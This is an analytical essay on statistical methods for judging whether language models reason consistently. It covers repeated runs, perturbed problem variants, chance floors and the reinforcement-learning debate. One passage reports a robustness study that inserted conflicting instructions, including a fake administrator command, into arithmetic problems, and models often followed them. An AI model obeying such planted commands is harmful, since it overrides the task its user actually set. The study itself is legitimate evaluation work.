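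Each seed had to test a single ability, be simple to explain, be solvable without expert knowledge and be surprising for a leading model to fail. At least one of five models (GPT-5.5, two Claude models and two versions of Gemini 3.1) also had to get it wrong at least once in four runs. 321 seeds met these conditions.

Each of the five models ran every seed four times, so every seed had 20 chances to produce a failure. A seed that all five models failed 5% of the time would have a 64% chance of meeting the last condition, and one that they failed 1% of the time would have an 18% chance. So although the exam was built by searching for failures, it can include questions that most models nearly always get right.

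The finished exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, covering 20 of the abilities. Each family has a seed prompt and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). At least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. Of the families, 79 include images and 57 are text only (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

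The best of the 18 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single run and scored 92.4% on the main measure, family pass^4. The top five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

The name "family pass^4" is easy to misread as the chance of four correct answers in a row. Under that reading, if errors were independent, the top five models' single-run success rates of 96% to 98% would give scores of 0.96^4 to 0.98^4, or 85% to 92%. This is close to the range the five models scored, so the whole drop would appear to come from independent errors compounding over four runs.

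But as Faisal explains, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers each of the four prompts correctly in all four runs, or 16 times in total. If errors were independent, models that are right 96% to 98% of the time would score only 52% to 72% (0.96^16 to 0.98^16). The models did much better, so their wrong answers are concentrated in a few families.

This concentration is strong in GPT-6.2 Astra, which got 2.2% of its answers wrong, an average of 0.35 per family of 16. If the errors were independent, about 30% of families would contain at least one, and those families would average 1.2 wrong answers each. In fact, only 7.6% of families contained an error, so those families must have averaged about 4.6 wrong answers each.

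The drop from 97.8% to 92.4% therefore isn't evidence of hidden unreliability. Any model that makes mistakes will score lower when it has to answer the same question correctly 16 times. GPT-6.2 Astra's score fell by about 5 points, but it would have fallen by 28 if its mistakes were independent from one attempt to the next.

Even a model that always gives the same answer to a repeated prompt could get nearly the same scores. Suppose it always fails 12 of the 544 prompts, spread across ten families, and always solves the rest. It would solve 97.8% of the prompts on a single run and get full credit for 126 of the 136 families, or 92.6%. Its success would vary between variants of a question but never between runs.

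Kelly and colleagues also report family pass@4, which was 100% for the top five models, and call the difference between the two measures the Family Reliability Gap. Across all 18 models, the gap ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Faisal describes family pass@4 as solving a family at least once. If that means one right answer in a family is enough, the imaginary model would also score 100% and have a gap of 7.4 points, almost the same as GPT-6.2 Astra's. The gap therefore combines two kinds of inconsistency. Reporting pass^4 for single prompts, which Kelly and colleagues also define, separates the two. If a model's pass^4 on single prompts equals its success rate on a single run, its answers don't vary between runs.

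Errors in reading images may be one reason failures cluster. Misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects for another 23%. If a model can't detect how two lines cross in a picture, it may well fail every time it is given that picture, and the repeated failure would be one of perception.

The family scores are also less precise than you might expect from 544 prompts. Prompts in the same family tend to succeed or fail together, so Kelly and colleagues treated each family as a unit when they calculated the margins of error. With 136 families, a score of 92.4% has a margin of roughly 4 or 5 points either way. They ran each prompt six times. If they used the estimate of pass^k given above, a prompt with five right answers would score C(5, 4)/C(6, 4), or 5/15, so one wrong answer out of the family's 24 would remove two-thirds of the model's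 credit for that family.

### What BrainBench's totals reveal

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on 100 riddles similar to the car wash question. In one, a boat needs repairs, and the model must choose whether to walk or sail it to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore. Consistency, the share of questions a model got right in every run, was on average 10.3 percentage points lower than accuracy.

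Tang describes ten runs per question, but the results fit only three. Each model's total is out of 300 answers, which is three for each of the 100 questions. Scores for each riddle category are also multiples of one-fifteenth, as they would be with five questions and three runs each. The published consistency scores are therefore estimates of pass^3. They would probably have been lower with ten runs, because a question with an 80% success rate has a 51% chance of three right answers in a row but only an 11% chance of ten.

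The totals also show roughly how many questions had mixed results. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking gave 241 right answers and was always right on 74 questions. Those 74 questions account for 222 right answers, which leaves 19 for the questions with mixed results. Each mixed question had one or two right answers, so there were between 10 and 19 of them. The table gives the same calculation for three other models and allows for the three questions that no model ever solved.

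| Model | Right answers out of 300 | Questions always right | Mixed results | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 241 | 74 | 10–19 | 7–16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 223 | 58 | 25–39 | 3–17 |
| GPT-5.4, extended thinking | 222 | 64 | 15–30 | 6–21 |
| GPT-4o | 119 | 27 | 19–38 | 35–54 |

The description "can reason, but not consistently" fits Claude Haiku 4.5 on at least a quarter of the riddles and, as far as three runs can show, Claude Opus 4.6 on fewer than a fifth. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost the same accuracy, but GPT-5.4 was right every time on six more questions. GPT-4o failed at least 35 questions every time, and it is simpler to say that it couldn't solve these. The true number of questions with varying results is probably higher for every model, since three runs can easily agree by chance.

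Another language model graded the answers. Tang checked its grades against human judgements, but even a few grading errors can make a consistent model look inconsistent. If the grader rejected 2% of right answers at random, a model that always answered correctly would be marked right every time on only about 94 of 100 questions over three runs, and on about 82 over ten.

Tang also reports that extended thinking sometimes makes answers worse. GPT-5.4's score on questions about everyday physics fell by 26.7 percentage points with extended thinking, which Tang interprets as overthinking. But the drop was only four answers out of 15, and a change on a single question could account for three of them. The experiment would need more questions and more runs to show that extended thinking made the answers worse.

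### How many runs are enough

A clean record over a few runs is weak evidence of consistency. If a model's failure rate on an item is f, it gets n runs right with probability (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all correct | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
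| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A model that answers a question correctly eight times in a row might still fail on it nearly a third of the time. (The rule of three gives 3/8, or 38%, but it is accurate only for larger numbers of runs.) About 60 runs without an error are needed to support the claim that a model solves a particular item at least 95% of the time, and about 300 for 99%.

The bound applies to an item the tester chose before seeing the results. If a model has a 90% success rate on each of 100 items, about 35 of them will have a perfect record after ten runs. A tester who then lists these 35 as mastered will be wrong about all of them.

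A claim about a whole set of items requires far fewer runs per item. Two runs of each item are enough to estimate how much of the error is scatter. For an item with success rate p, one run is right and the other wrong with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single run. Suppose a tester runs 100 items twice, gets 140 right answers out of 200, and finds 12 items with one right and one wrong. The error rate is 0.30 and the average variance is half of 0.12, or 0.06, so about 20% of the error is scatter and the rest recurs. Two runs give little information about any single item, but they are enough to distinguish the two models at the start of this section, since one would give about 42 mixed items and the other none.

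New items improve an estimate of the average success rate more than repeats do, unless every item has the same success rate. With 1,000 runs, a tester could run 1,000 items once or 100 items ten times. If the model always solves 70% of items and never solves the rest, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 items and 9 points with 100, because the repeats add no information. If every item has a success rate of 70%, the margin is about 3 points either way. But a tester can't measure consistency by running each item only once, so a sensible plan is to run many items two or three times and then choose some at random for 60 runs or more.

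### Why temperature 0 is no cure

Setting the temperature to 0 is no substitute for asking the question many times. The model then always picks the most likely next token, so its answers hardly vary, but they can still be wrong. DeepSeek-R1, for example, did worse on the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi at temperature 0 than with normal sampling.

The most likely first token doesn't always lead to the most likely answer. Suppose a model begins its working with "First" 40% of the time, "Let" 35% of the time and "Since" 25% of the time. If "First" always leads to a wrong answer and the other two always lead to the right one, the model is right in 60% of runs at temperature 1. At temperature 0 it always begins with "First", so it is always wrong. With other numbers, a model that is usually wrong at temperature 1 could always be right at temperature 0.

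Temperature 0 removes the variance and leaves an error that is all bias. The tester can no longer see that the model was close to choosing differently. A slight change in the wording of the question might make "Let" more likely than "First" and turn the wrong answer into a right one, so the model can still be inconsistent across different wordings. Princeton University's team found that agents differ widely in how much such rewording affects them.

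Voting across several runs is usually a better remedy. Hägele and colleagues found that combining runs reduced error-incoherence. If a model is right 70% of the time on an item with two possible answers, the majority of five runs is right 84% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, because voting strengthens whichever answer the model tends to give. A tester who uses voting should report it with the result. Even a perfect score, with or without voting, doesn't show whether the model works out the answer each time or has memorised it.

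## Changing the question to separate reasoning from recall

A model might answer a question correctly in 300 runs out of 300 without taking any of the steps that lead to the answer, if the question and its answer appeared often enough in the training text. Reasoning should also work on a problem with the same structure but different details, so one way to test for it is to change the details.

### One question changed in five ways

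A train leaves at 9:40 and takes 50 minutes. When does it arrive? The answer is 10:30. The table gives a variant of this question for each of the usual kinds of change.

| Change | Variant | Right answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | A 50-minute train journey begins at 9:40. At what time does it end? | 10:30 | Whether success depends on particular words |
| New names or numbers | A bus leaves at 2:25 and takes 45 minutes. When does it arrive? | 3:10 | Whether the model has memorised the answer |
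| Irrelevant clause | A train with six carriages, two of them closed, leaves at 9:40 and takes 50 minutes. When does it arrive? | 10:30 | Whether the model uses only the facts that matter |
| Altered rule | Suppose an hour has 80 minutes. A train leaves at 9:40 and takes 50 minutes. When does it arrive? | 10:10 | Whether the model can follow a stated rule against habit |
| Linked question | A train arrives at 10:30 after 50 minutes. When did it leave? | 9:40 | Whether the model's answers agree with each other |

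A model that had only memorised the original answer could be right when the question is reworded or given an irrelevant clause, but it would fail with new numbers. With the altered rule, it would probably still answer 10:30.

Success with new numbers is fairly weak evidence of reasoning here, because the training text must contain many sums with clock times. It contains very few with an 80-minute hour, so success under the altered rule is stronger evidence. Failure under that rule is harder to interpret, because the model may have misunderstood it. A tester can check this separately by asking what time comes one minute after 9:79.

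Linked questions can expose an error even if the tester doesn't know the right answer, because two answers that contradict each other can't both be correct. Agreement between the answers is weaker evidence, because both can depend on the same mistake. A model that wrongly counted 100 minutes to the hour would calculate the train's arrival time as 9:90, and would then work back from 9:90 to 9:40 without contradicting itself.

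### School problems with new numbers and useless facts

The best-known test of this kind uses GSM8K, a public collection of about 8,800 school arithmetic problems, so models may have seen the answers in training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates by replacing the names and numbers with blanks. A program filled in each template 50 times, following rules that kept the problems sensible, such as requiring a whole-number answer. They tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 problems.

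They also wrote versions with a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but two of the models, o1-mini and Llama3-8B, subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
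|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8B (instruct) | 74% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Most models did a little worse with new names and numbers, and new numbers lowered scores more than new names did. Every model did worse with the irrelevant clause, usually by a lot. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models don't reason logically but "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data".

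GSM-Symbolic based part of its case on the variation in scores between its 50 sets of problems. Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, although the sets differed only in names and numbers. But any model that is right 79% of the time will do better on some sets than on others by chance. If Gemma2-9B had a 79% chance of solving each problem, its scores on sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The actual standard deviation was 3.0, so the variation provides no evidence beyond the average score.

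The drop from the original problems is also less certain than it looks. Phi-3.5-mini scored 88% on the originals and averaged 82.1% on the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact, which makes the difference about 12 times its standard error. But the 88% comes from only 100 problems, and a simple correction for sampling error reduces the ratio to about 1.8, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Ivanova and colleagues raised this objection in 2025, and Mirzadeh and colleagues have since acknowledged that their drops are not significant under its assumptions.

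A fuller re-analysis came from Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They ran 20 of the models again and used a method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Eight models showed a significant change. Chance alone would produce about one in 20, so the effect is probably real for some models, but it is far from universal. (A drop that isn't significant may still be real, since 100 original problems are too few to detect a small one.)

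Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges close. Once they allowed for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Altering the prompt revealed other causes. The drop in one small model, phi-2, disappeared when it wrote a program and left the arithmetic to a computer. In another, gemma-2b, the drop disappeared when the worked examples in the prompt listed the known quantities before solving. They found a better explanation than copied patterns for all but two models.

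They didn't re-examine the problems with irrelevant clauses, where drops such as GPT-4o's 32 points are much too large to be luck. Those questions may mislead people too. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so a pupil might also assume that the small kiwis should be left out, and Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't test people. Other errors are harder to explain this way. One problem asked what Liam should pay for school supplies now, and mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year. The right answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90.

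### Alice's brothers and sisters

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, avoided the problem of larger numbers by using a puzzle with almost no arithmetic. Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They made four versions that differed only in N and M, and kept both numbers at 7 or below.

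GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another, with all three styles of prompt. It answered each version 60 times. With that many runs, luck would rarely move the measured success rate more than 13 points from a true rate of 50%, so it can't explain the difference. GPT-4's average of 48% doesn't show this difference. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o averaged 51% and 59%, and their results also varied widely between versions. Most other models averaged below 40%.

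To find out why models failed the puzzle, Nezhurina and colleagues asked easier questions about the same family: how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. The total number of girls is M + 1, the same as the answer to the original puzzle. Models that failed the puzzle mostly got these questions right, whatever numbers were used. They could therefore read the question, add small numbers and count Alice as a girl. The easier questions don't require looking at the family from the brother's side, which is the step the puzzle is meant to test.

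This is unusually clear evidence that a model can reason about something, but not consistently. But each puzzle had only four to six versions, all of much the same type, so the results don't show how common such swings are. It is also unclear why particular numbers should matter.

Models that write out their reasoning at length did better. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% and o1-mini 53%, though their scores still varied widely. o1-preview scored higher and varied much less. Success on harder problems did not guarantee success on this puzzle. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning solved 94% of a set of competition mathematics problems but answered the friends puzzle correctly only 0.3% of the time.

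### Altered alphabets and the counting objection

If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m. In 2023, the psychologist Taylor Webb and two colleagues reported that GPT-3 beat the average student on most puzzles like this, and concluded that it had acquired the ability to reason by analogy. In *Response* (2023), Hodel and West objected that GPT-3 might be relying on its familiarity with the ordinary alphabet, and tested it with a shuffled one.

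Lewis and Mitchell (2024) did this more systematically in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, or replaced the alphabet with a list of symbols, and gave the new order in the prompt. They also gave the puzzles to 263 people. On the simplest puzzles, people were right 75% of the time across all the alphabets, compared with 49% for GPT-3 and 45% for GPT-4. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models got worse as the alphabet became stranger. On harder puzzles people also did badly, and the contrast was weaker.

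Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a shuffled alphabet also tests counting, because the solver has to work out each letter's position in the list, and that language models were known to count badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run short programs, it used them to find the positions and did about as well as people. Many of its remaining errors followed a different but valid rule, as people's errors often do.

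Lewis and Mitchell answered that solving these puzzles requires knowing only which letter comes next, not that b is the sixth letter. They had checked this separately, and GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter at least 97% of the time. They also pointed out that writing programs helped less with puzzles about sorting letters or correcting a sequence, and that Webb and colleagues hadn't tried writing programs with the symbols.

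The experiment with programs also changed more than counting. GPT-4 was told to give only the answer when it worked without programs, but not when it could use them. In that case it usually wrote out long working, which might have helped by itself. On the other side, the separate check doesn't fully answer the objection, because naming one next letter is easier than keeping track of several while looking for a pattern.

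Lewis and Mitchell's other puzzles are better evidence because they need no counting through an alphabet. In one type, the solver fills in the missing number in a grid of nine cells. The gap is normally at the bottom right. When Lewis and Mitchell moved it elsewhere, GPT-4's success rate fell from 81% to 48%, although it could say where the gap was in all nine positions. People's rose from 72% to 77%. Replacing the digits with symbols had little effect on either success rate. GPT-4 therefore handled unfamiliar symbols much better than an unfamiliar position, a difference that would be lost in a general verdict on whether it reasons by analogy.

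*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found that Llama-3.1 70B, like OpenAI's models, did worse as the alphabet moved further from the ordinary one. But counting is now much less of an obstacle. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without written reasoning and 99.3% of the time with extensive written reasoning. Two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition. Repeating the alphabet experiment on such models could largely rule out counting errors as an explanation for failures.

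### Rewording, model size and written reasoning

Rewording should be the easiest change for a model to handle. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions from two tests of factual knowledge and two of mathematics, including GSM8K. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks removed any that seemed to change the meaning or barely changed the words. The researchers turned off random sampling so that differences between answers would come from the wording.

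Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points, but this hid many changes in individual answers. On one factual test, Qwen-3 1.7B had the same accuracy on the original questions as when Faghih and colleagues took the most common result across paraphrases. Yet the two results differed on 23% of the questions, because gains and losses cancelled out. (Some of these were changes between a wrong answer and no answer.)

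Larger models were more consistent. The table shows how many of the GSM8K problems had both right and wrong answers across different wordings.

| Model | Problems with mixed results |
|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 48% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 32% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 23% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 17% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15% |

Letting the Qwen-3 models write long working before they answered made them both more accurate and more consistent, but it didn't remove the problem.

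Some of the remaining inconsistency may come from faulty paraphrases. Each of the 13 models lost 3 to 7 points on average when the GSM8K problems were paraphrased, whether it had started at 63% or 95%. A few faulty paraphrases would produce this kind of uniform loss. People who checked about 1,250 pairs of questions agreed that 92% to 98% of the pairs were equivalent, depending on the test. If each problem had ten paraphrases and 2% of paraphrases were faulty, 18% of problems would have at least one faulty version, which is more than the share on which GPT-4.1 gave mixed results. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks left their conclusions unchanged, but a claim about the strongest models needs paraphrases that people have checked one by one.

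### Steady under surface changes, weak on impossible premises

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) reused the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic. A language model generated 5,673 changed versions, and automatic checks accepted 4,473. Some had new wording, spelling mistakes, a different layout or irrelevant sentences. Others added instructions that conflicted with the task, from a mild suggestion of the wrong operation to a fake command from an administrator. A last group had no answer, so the model being tested had to point out what was wrong.

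The table gives success rates for four models. Except in the last row, the rates for changed problems are weighted toward versions that differ more from the original.

| Type of problem | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 94% | 89% | 72% |
| Reworded | 97% | 92% | 87% | 69% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 97% | 95% | 68% | 73% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87% | 74% | 69% | 56% |
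| Impossible premise | 7–8% | 7–8% | 7–8% | 47% |

Irrelevant sentences barely affected the two stronger models, though they had hurt the performance of every model tested in 2024. But these sentences were different from the 2024 ones, and a checker had confirmed that they were irrelevant. They may have been less misleading than the remark about the small kiwis, so the result doesn't show that newer models would pass the older test.

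The drop under conflicting instructions is hard to count as a reasoning failure. A model that follows a command to add instead of multiplying may be able to solve the problem but have prioritized the wrong instruction. This matters a great deal to anyone using the model, but it should be treated as a separate claim.

The results on impossible premises are more troubling. Given a problem in which, to invent an example, 20 passengers get off a bus carrying 12, the models usually did the arithmetic and gave a number. This may be partly because the prompt required a final number in a fixed format. But that can't be the whole explanation, because under the same instructions the models noticed missing information 92% to 95% of the time. The weakest model, Phi-4 mini, did best on impossible premises, which suggests that the test measures a habit of questioning the problem more than skill in solving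 it. A language model also graded these answers, and Golsefid acknowledges that people still need to check a sample of its grades.

None of these four models is among the strongest of late 2026. Newer models do well on many changed questions, as the prompt families in Humanity's First Exam show, but their results can still differ widely. *The Riddle Riddle* edited riddles to remove the trick, which should make them easier, and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 98% to 91% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 99% to 30%.

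### How to judge a drop

A drop is informative only if the variants are as hard as the original. In the train question, replacing 9:40 and 50 minutes with 9:10 and 20 minutes makes the sum easier because the journey no longer runs past the hour. A tester should therefore keep the features that make a problem hard, such as the number of steps and the size of the numbers, the same and let a program fill in the rest. It also helps to test a model whose training ended before anyone published the original problem. That model can't have memorised the answer, so if it does worse on the variants too, they are probably harder.

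People should answer the variants too, because if they fail a variant as often as the model does, the failure is no evidence that the model in particular lacks the ability. The stew story that Studdiford and Lupyan used is an example. With the number grids, however, people did slightly better when the gap moved, so GPT-4's drop of 33 points is strong evidence of a weakness in the model. Lewis and Mitchell's story puzzles are much less informative, because there were only 18 stories, and rewording the correct answers lowered people's success rate by 8 points and GPT-4's by 14. A variant may also be harder for a model in ways that people don't notice, so separate checks of counting or reading are useful.

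The size of the drop gives a rough measure of how much success depended on the original version. If a model's success rate falls from a to b on equally hard variants, the share of its original successes that didn't carry over is at least

(a − b) / a

GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48% when the gap in the number grids was moved, a loss of about 41% of its original score. Phi-3.5-mini lost about 7% of its original score on the school problems with new numbers, even if the whole drop is real. A model that only recalled answers would fall to the accuracy it could reach by guessing. GPT-4's 48% was well above that accuracy, which was low for the number grids because GPT-4 had to produce the answer itself.

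The spread between variants matters as much as the average, just as it does between separate items. If a model averages 80% because it is always right on eight of ten variants and always wrong on the other two, it has a specific weakness that the tester can look for. Running each variant about 30 times is enough to distinguish this model from one that is right 80% of the time on all ten. The tester should also count changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right, so that they don't cancel out.

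A large drop in accuracy after a fair change to the question refutes the claim that the model uses a method that works whatever the surface details, but it doesn't prove that the model was only recalling answers. The model may still have a method that works in some cases, or a sound one that fails with large numbers or an unusual format. GPT-4 may have kept most of its success on the grids after the change, which a memorised list of answers would not explain.

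### When nothing drops

A steady success rate can also mislead, because developers may have trained the model on similar variants. In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) argues that changing the numbers in a question doesn't solve this problem, since a model can learn the question's form as well as its details. Fodor cites an estimate that familiarity with types of task raised GPT-3 models' scores on older tests by about 20 points.

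The Alice puzzle, which Nezhurina and colleagues published in May 2024, is a direct example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the following month, was right almost every time on all four versions, and also when Bob replaced Alice. But it did badly on an unpublished version that mentioned both Alice and Bob. To see whether training could cause this pattern, Nezhurina and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original puzzle. Its success rate rose from almost zero to nearly 100% on most versions, but it still did badly on the puzzle with both names. This shows that training on variants can remove a drop in accuracy without giving a model a more general ability, though it doesn't prove that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had seen the puzzle.

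The best protection against recall is to write new templates, keep them private until the test is over, and include changes of different sizes. For the train question, the changes might be new times, then an hour of 80 minutes, then a calendar with nine-day weeks. If a model succeeds with new times but fails with the longer hour, it may have learned a method for ordinary clocks. That would support the claim that it can add times reliably, but not that it can work with any system of units someone explains to it.

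## Allowing for lucky answers

A new template can stop a model from recalling an answer, but the model may still guess it. In 2020, a participant in the thread about GPT-3 argued that guessing couldn't explain much. "What is six plus eight?" has infinitely many wrong answers and only one right one, so a model that gets it right in 3 of 10 tries must be doing more than guessing. The participant added that this argument is less convincing if the model tends to reply with small numbers, since it could then easily produce 14 by chance.

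### How the chance floor changes the verdict

Suppose a model picks a number from 1 to 20 at random in each run. It has a 0.05 probability of being right each time, so it gets three or more right in ten runs with probability 0.01. If it picks only from 12 to 16, the five numbers nearest to the answer, that probability rises to 0.32. Three right answers out of ten are therefore strong evidence against guessing from the full range, but almost no evidence against guessing from the narrower one.

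The chance floor is the success rate a model would reach by guessing among plausible answers. It is 5% if 20 answers are plausible and 20% if five are. Another participant had noticed that GPT-3's wrong answers in arithmetic were often off by one, which suggests that the higher floor is more realistic. But a model whose answers are always within two of the correct sum can roughly estimate it. The original argument was therefore correct that the model had some arithmetic ability, but three right answers out of ten don't show that it could add.

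To measure how often a model gets "six plus eight" right by luck, a tester can also ask "five plus eight" and "seven plus eight" and count how often it answers 14. If it answers 14 in about 30% of runs for all three sums, its correct answers to "six plus eight" are not evidence that it is adding.

### Slips and guesses

Educational testing has a simple model for separating knowledge from luck, which we can apply to language models. Suppose that a model has mastered a share m of the items. It gives a wrong answer to a mastered item with probability s, the slip rate, and a right answer to any other item with probability g, the guess rate. Then

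success rate = m(1 − s) + (1 − m)g

The table shows three ways to reach a success rate of 60%.

| Share mastered (m) | Slip rate (s) | Guess rate (g) | Success rate | Right in both of two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 25% | 60% | 0.48 |
| 75% | 25% | 15% | 60% | 0.43 |
| 100% | 40% | None needed | 60% | 0.36 |

"Can reason, but not consistently" is a good description of a model that has mastered every item and slips 40% of the time, but a poor description of one that has mastered half the items, answers those very reliably, and guesses at the rest.

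A second run of each item helps to tell the three models apart. The probability that both runs are right is m(1 − s)² + (1 − m)g², shown in the last column. On 1,000 items, the models would get about 480, 430 and 360 right twice, which is enough of a difference to distinguish them. On 100 items, they would get about 48, 43 and 36, and luck could easily move each number by ten.

Two runs still can't determine all three unknowns, because they provide only two independent facts, such as how often both runs are right and how often exactly one is. A model with m = 70%, s = 17% and g = 7% would have the same 60% success rate as the model that has mastered half the items, and the same 0.48 probability of being right twice. A third run separates them, because the first model gets all three runs right with probability 0.40 and the second with probability 0.44. If the tester already knows the guess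 rate from the chance floor, only two unknowns remain and two runs are enough.

These calculations assume that runs are independent. Suppose a model has mastered half the items on a four-option multiple-choice test and, for each of the others, guesses the same option on every run. About a quarter of these guesses will be right every time, so repeated runs will make these lucky answers look like knowledge. The tester would estimate that the model had mastered about 63% of the items instead of 50%.

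They also assume that every mastered item has the same slip rate, and every other item the same guess rate. A model that has mastered everything, but slips 5% of the time on half the items and 75% of the time on the other half, would produce the same results as the model in the top row. This is because a 25% guess rate and a 75% slip rate both give correct answers 25% of the time. The chance floor can sometimes rule out guessing. If guessing would succeed only 1% of the time, a 25% success rate must have some other cause.

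Under the slip-and-guess model, a memorised item counts as mastered because the language model gets it right in nearly every run. Even a good estimate of m therefore includes any memorised items.

### Why many tries reward guessing

Luck matters most when a tester counts an item as solved if any of k runs is right, as pass@k does. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Monkeys* that the share of problems a model solved at least once often kept growing as the number of tries grew by a factor of thousands. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repair tasks, one model's share rose from 15.9% with one try to 56% with 250.

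But extra tries also help a guesser. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who guesses at random each time has a 0.1% chance of being right on one try, a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 tries and a 64% chance in 1,024.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) give a more extreme example in *Beyond Pass@k*. They tested a model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values, and it solved every problem at least once in 8,192 tries. Someone guessing among those 30 values would solve 97% of the problems within 100 tries.

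They also show mathematically why this happens. Let G(τ) be the share of problems that a model solves with a success rate of at least τ. Then

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ

This is a weighted average of G over all success rates. When k is 1, every value of τ has the same weight. When k is 256, 99% of the weight is on values of τ below 1.8%, so the score depends almost entirely on whether the model ever succeeds. Dragoi and colleagues recommend reporting G(τ) itself, which they call Cover@τ, at a low and a high value of τ.

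A low threshold needs enough runs to support it. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) points out that one right answer in k runs is enough to meet any threshold up to 1/k. With eight runs and a threshold of 0.125, a model that guesses correctly 5% of the time would pass on 34% of the items.

Another safeguard is to compare the model with a guesser that gets the same number of tries. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024), in *Keep Guessing?*, did this for mathematics and factual questions. Their guesser went through a list of answers, starting with the most common in the training set. For some models, the guesser solved more problems than repeated sampling from the model did. If a model can't beat such a list, its score over many tries isn't evidence of reasoning.

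Guessing a working program is much harder than guessing a number, but a wrong program can still pass if the tests are incomplete. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* shows that more tries don't solve this problem. If 10% of a model's programs are correct and another 5% are wrong but pass the tests, a third of the programs that pass will be wrong, however many the model writes.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

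In 2025, guessing became central to a dispute about whether a common training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, teaches models to reason or only makes them more consistent. In this method, a model attempts many problems, a program checks its final answers, and training makes the kinds of output that led to right answers more likely. The model before this training is called the base model.

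*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with trained ones at different numbers of tries. The table shows its results for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 difficult mathematics problems.

| Training steps | Solved on one try | Solved at least once in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
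| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the success rate, but it reduced the number of problems the model solved at least once by about 43. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in other mathematics tests, in programming and in problems with images. They concluded that the base model could already reach the solutions, and that training made it find them more often but narrowed the range of problems it could solve. On this view, the base model can reason, but not consistently, and training mainly improves the consistency. The loss isn't inevitable, since three of the six training methods they compared kept the 256-try score the same or raised it slightly.

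Guessing could explain part of the base model's advantage. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 at least once and its trained version solved 19. With 1,024 tries per problem, random guessing would also solve about 19. These totals alone don't establish whether either model was guessing.

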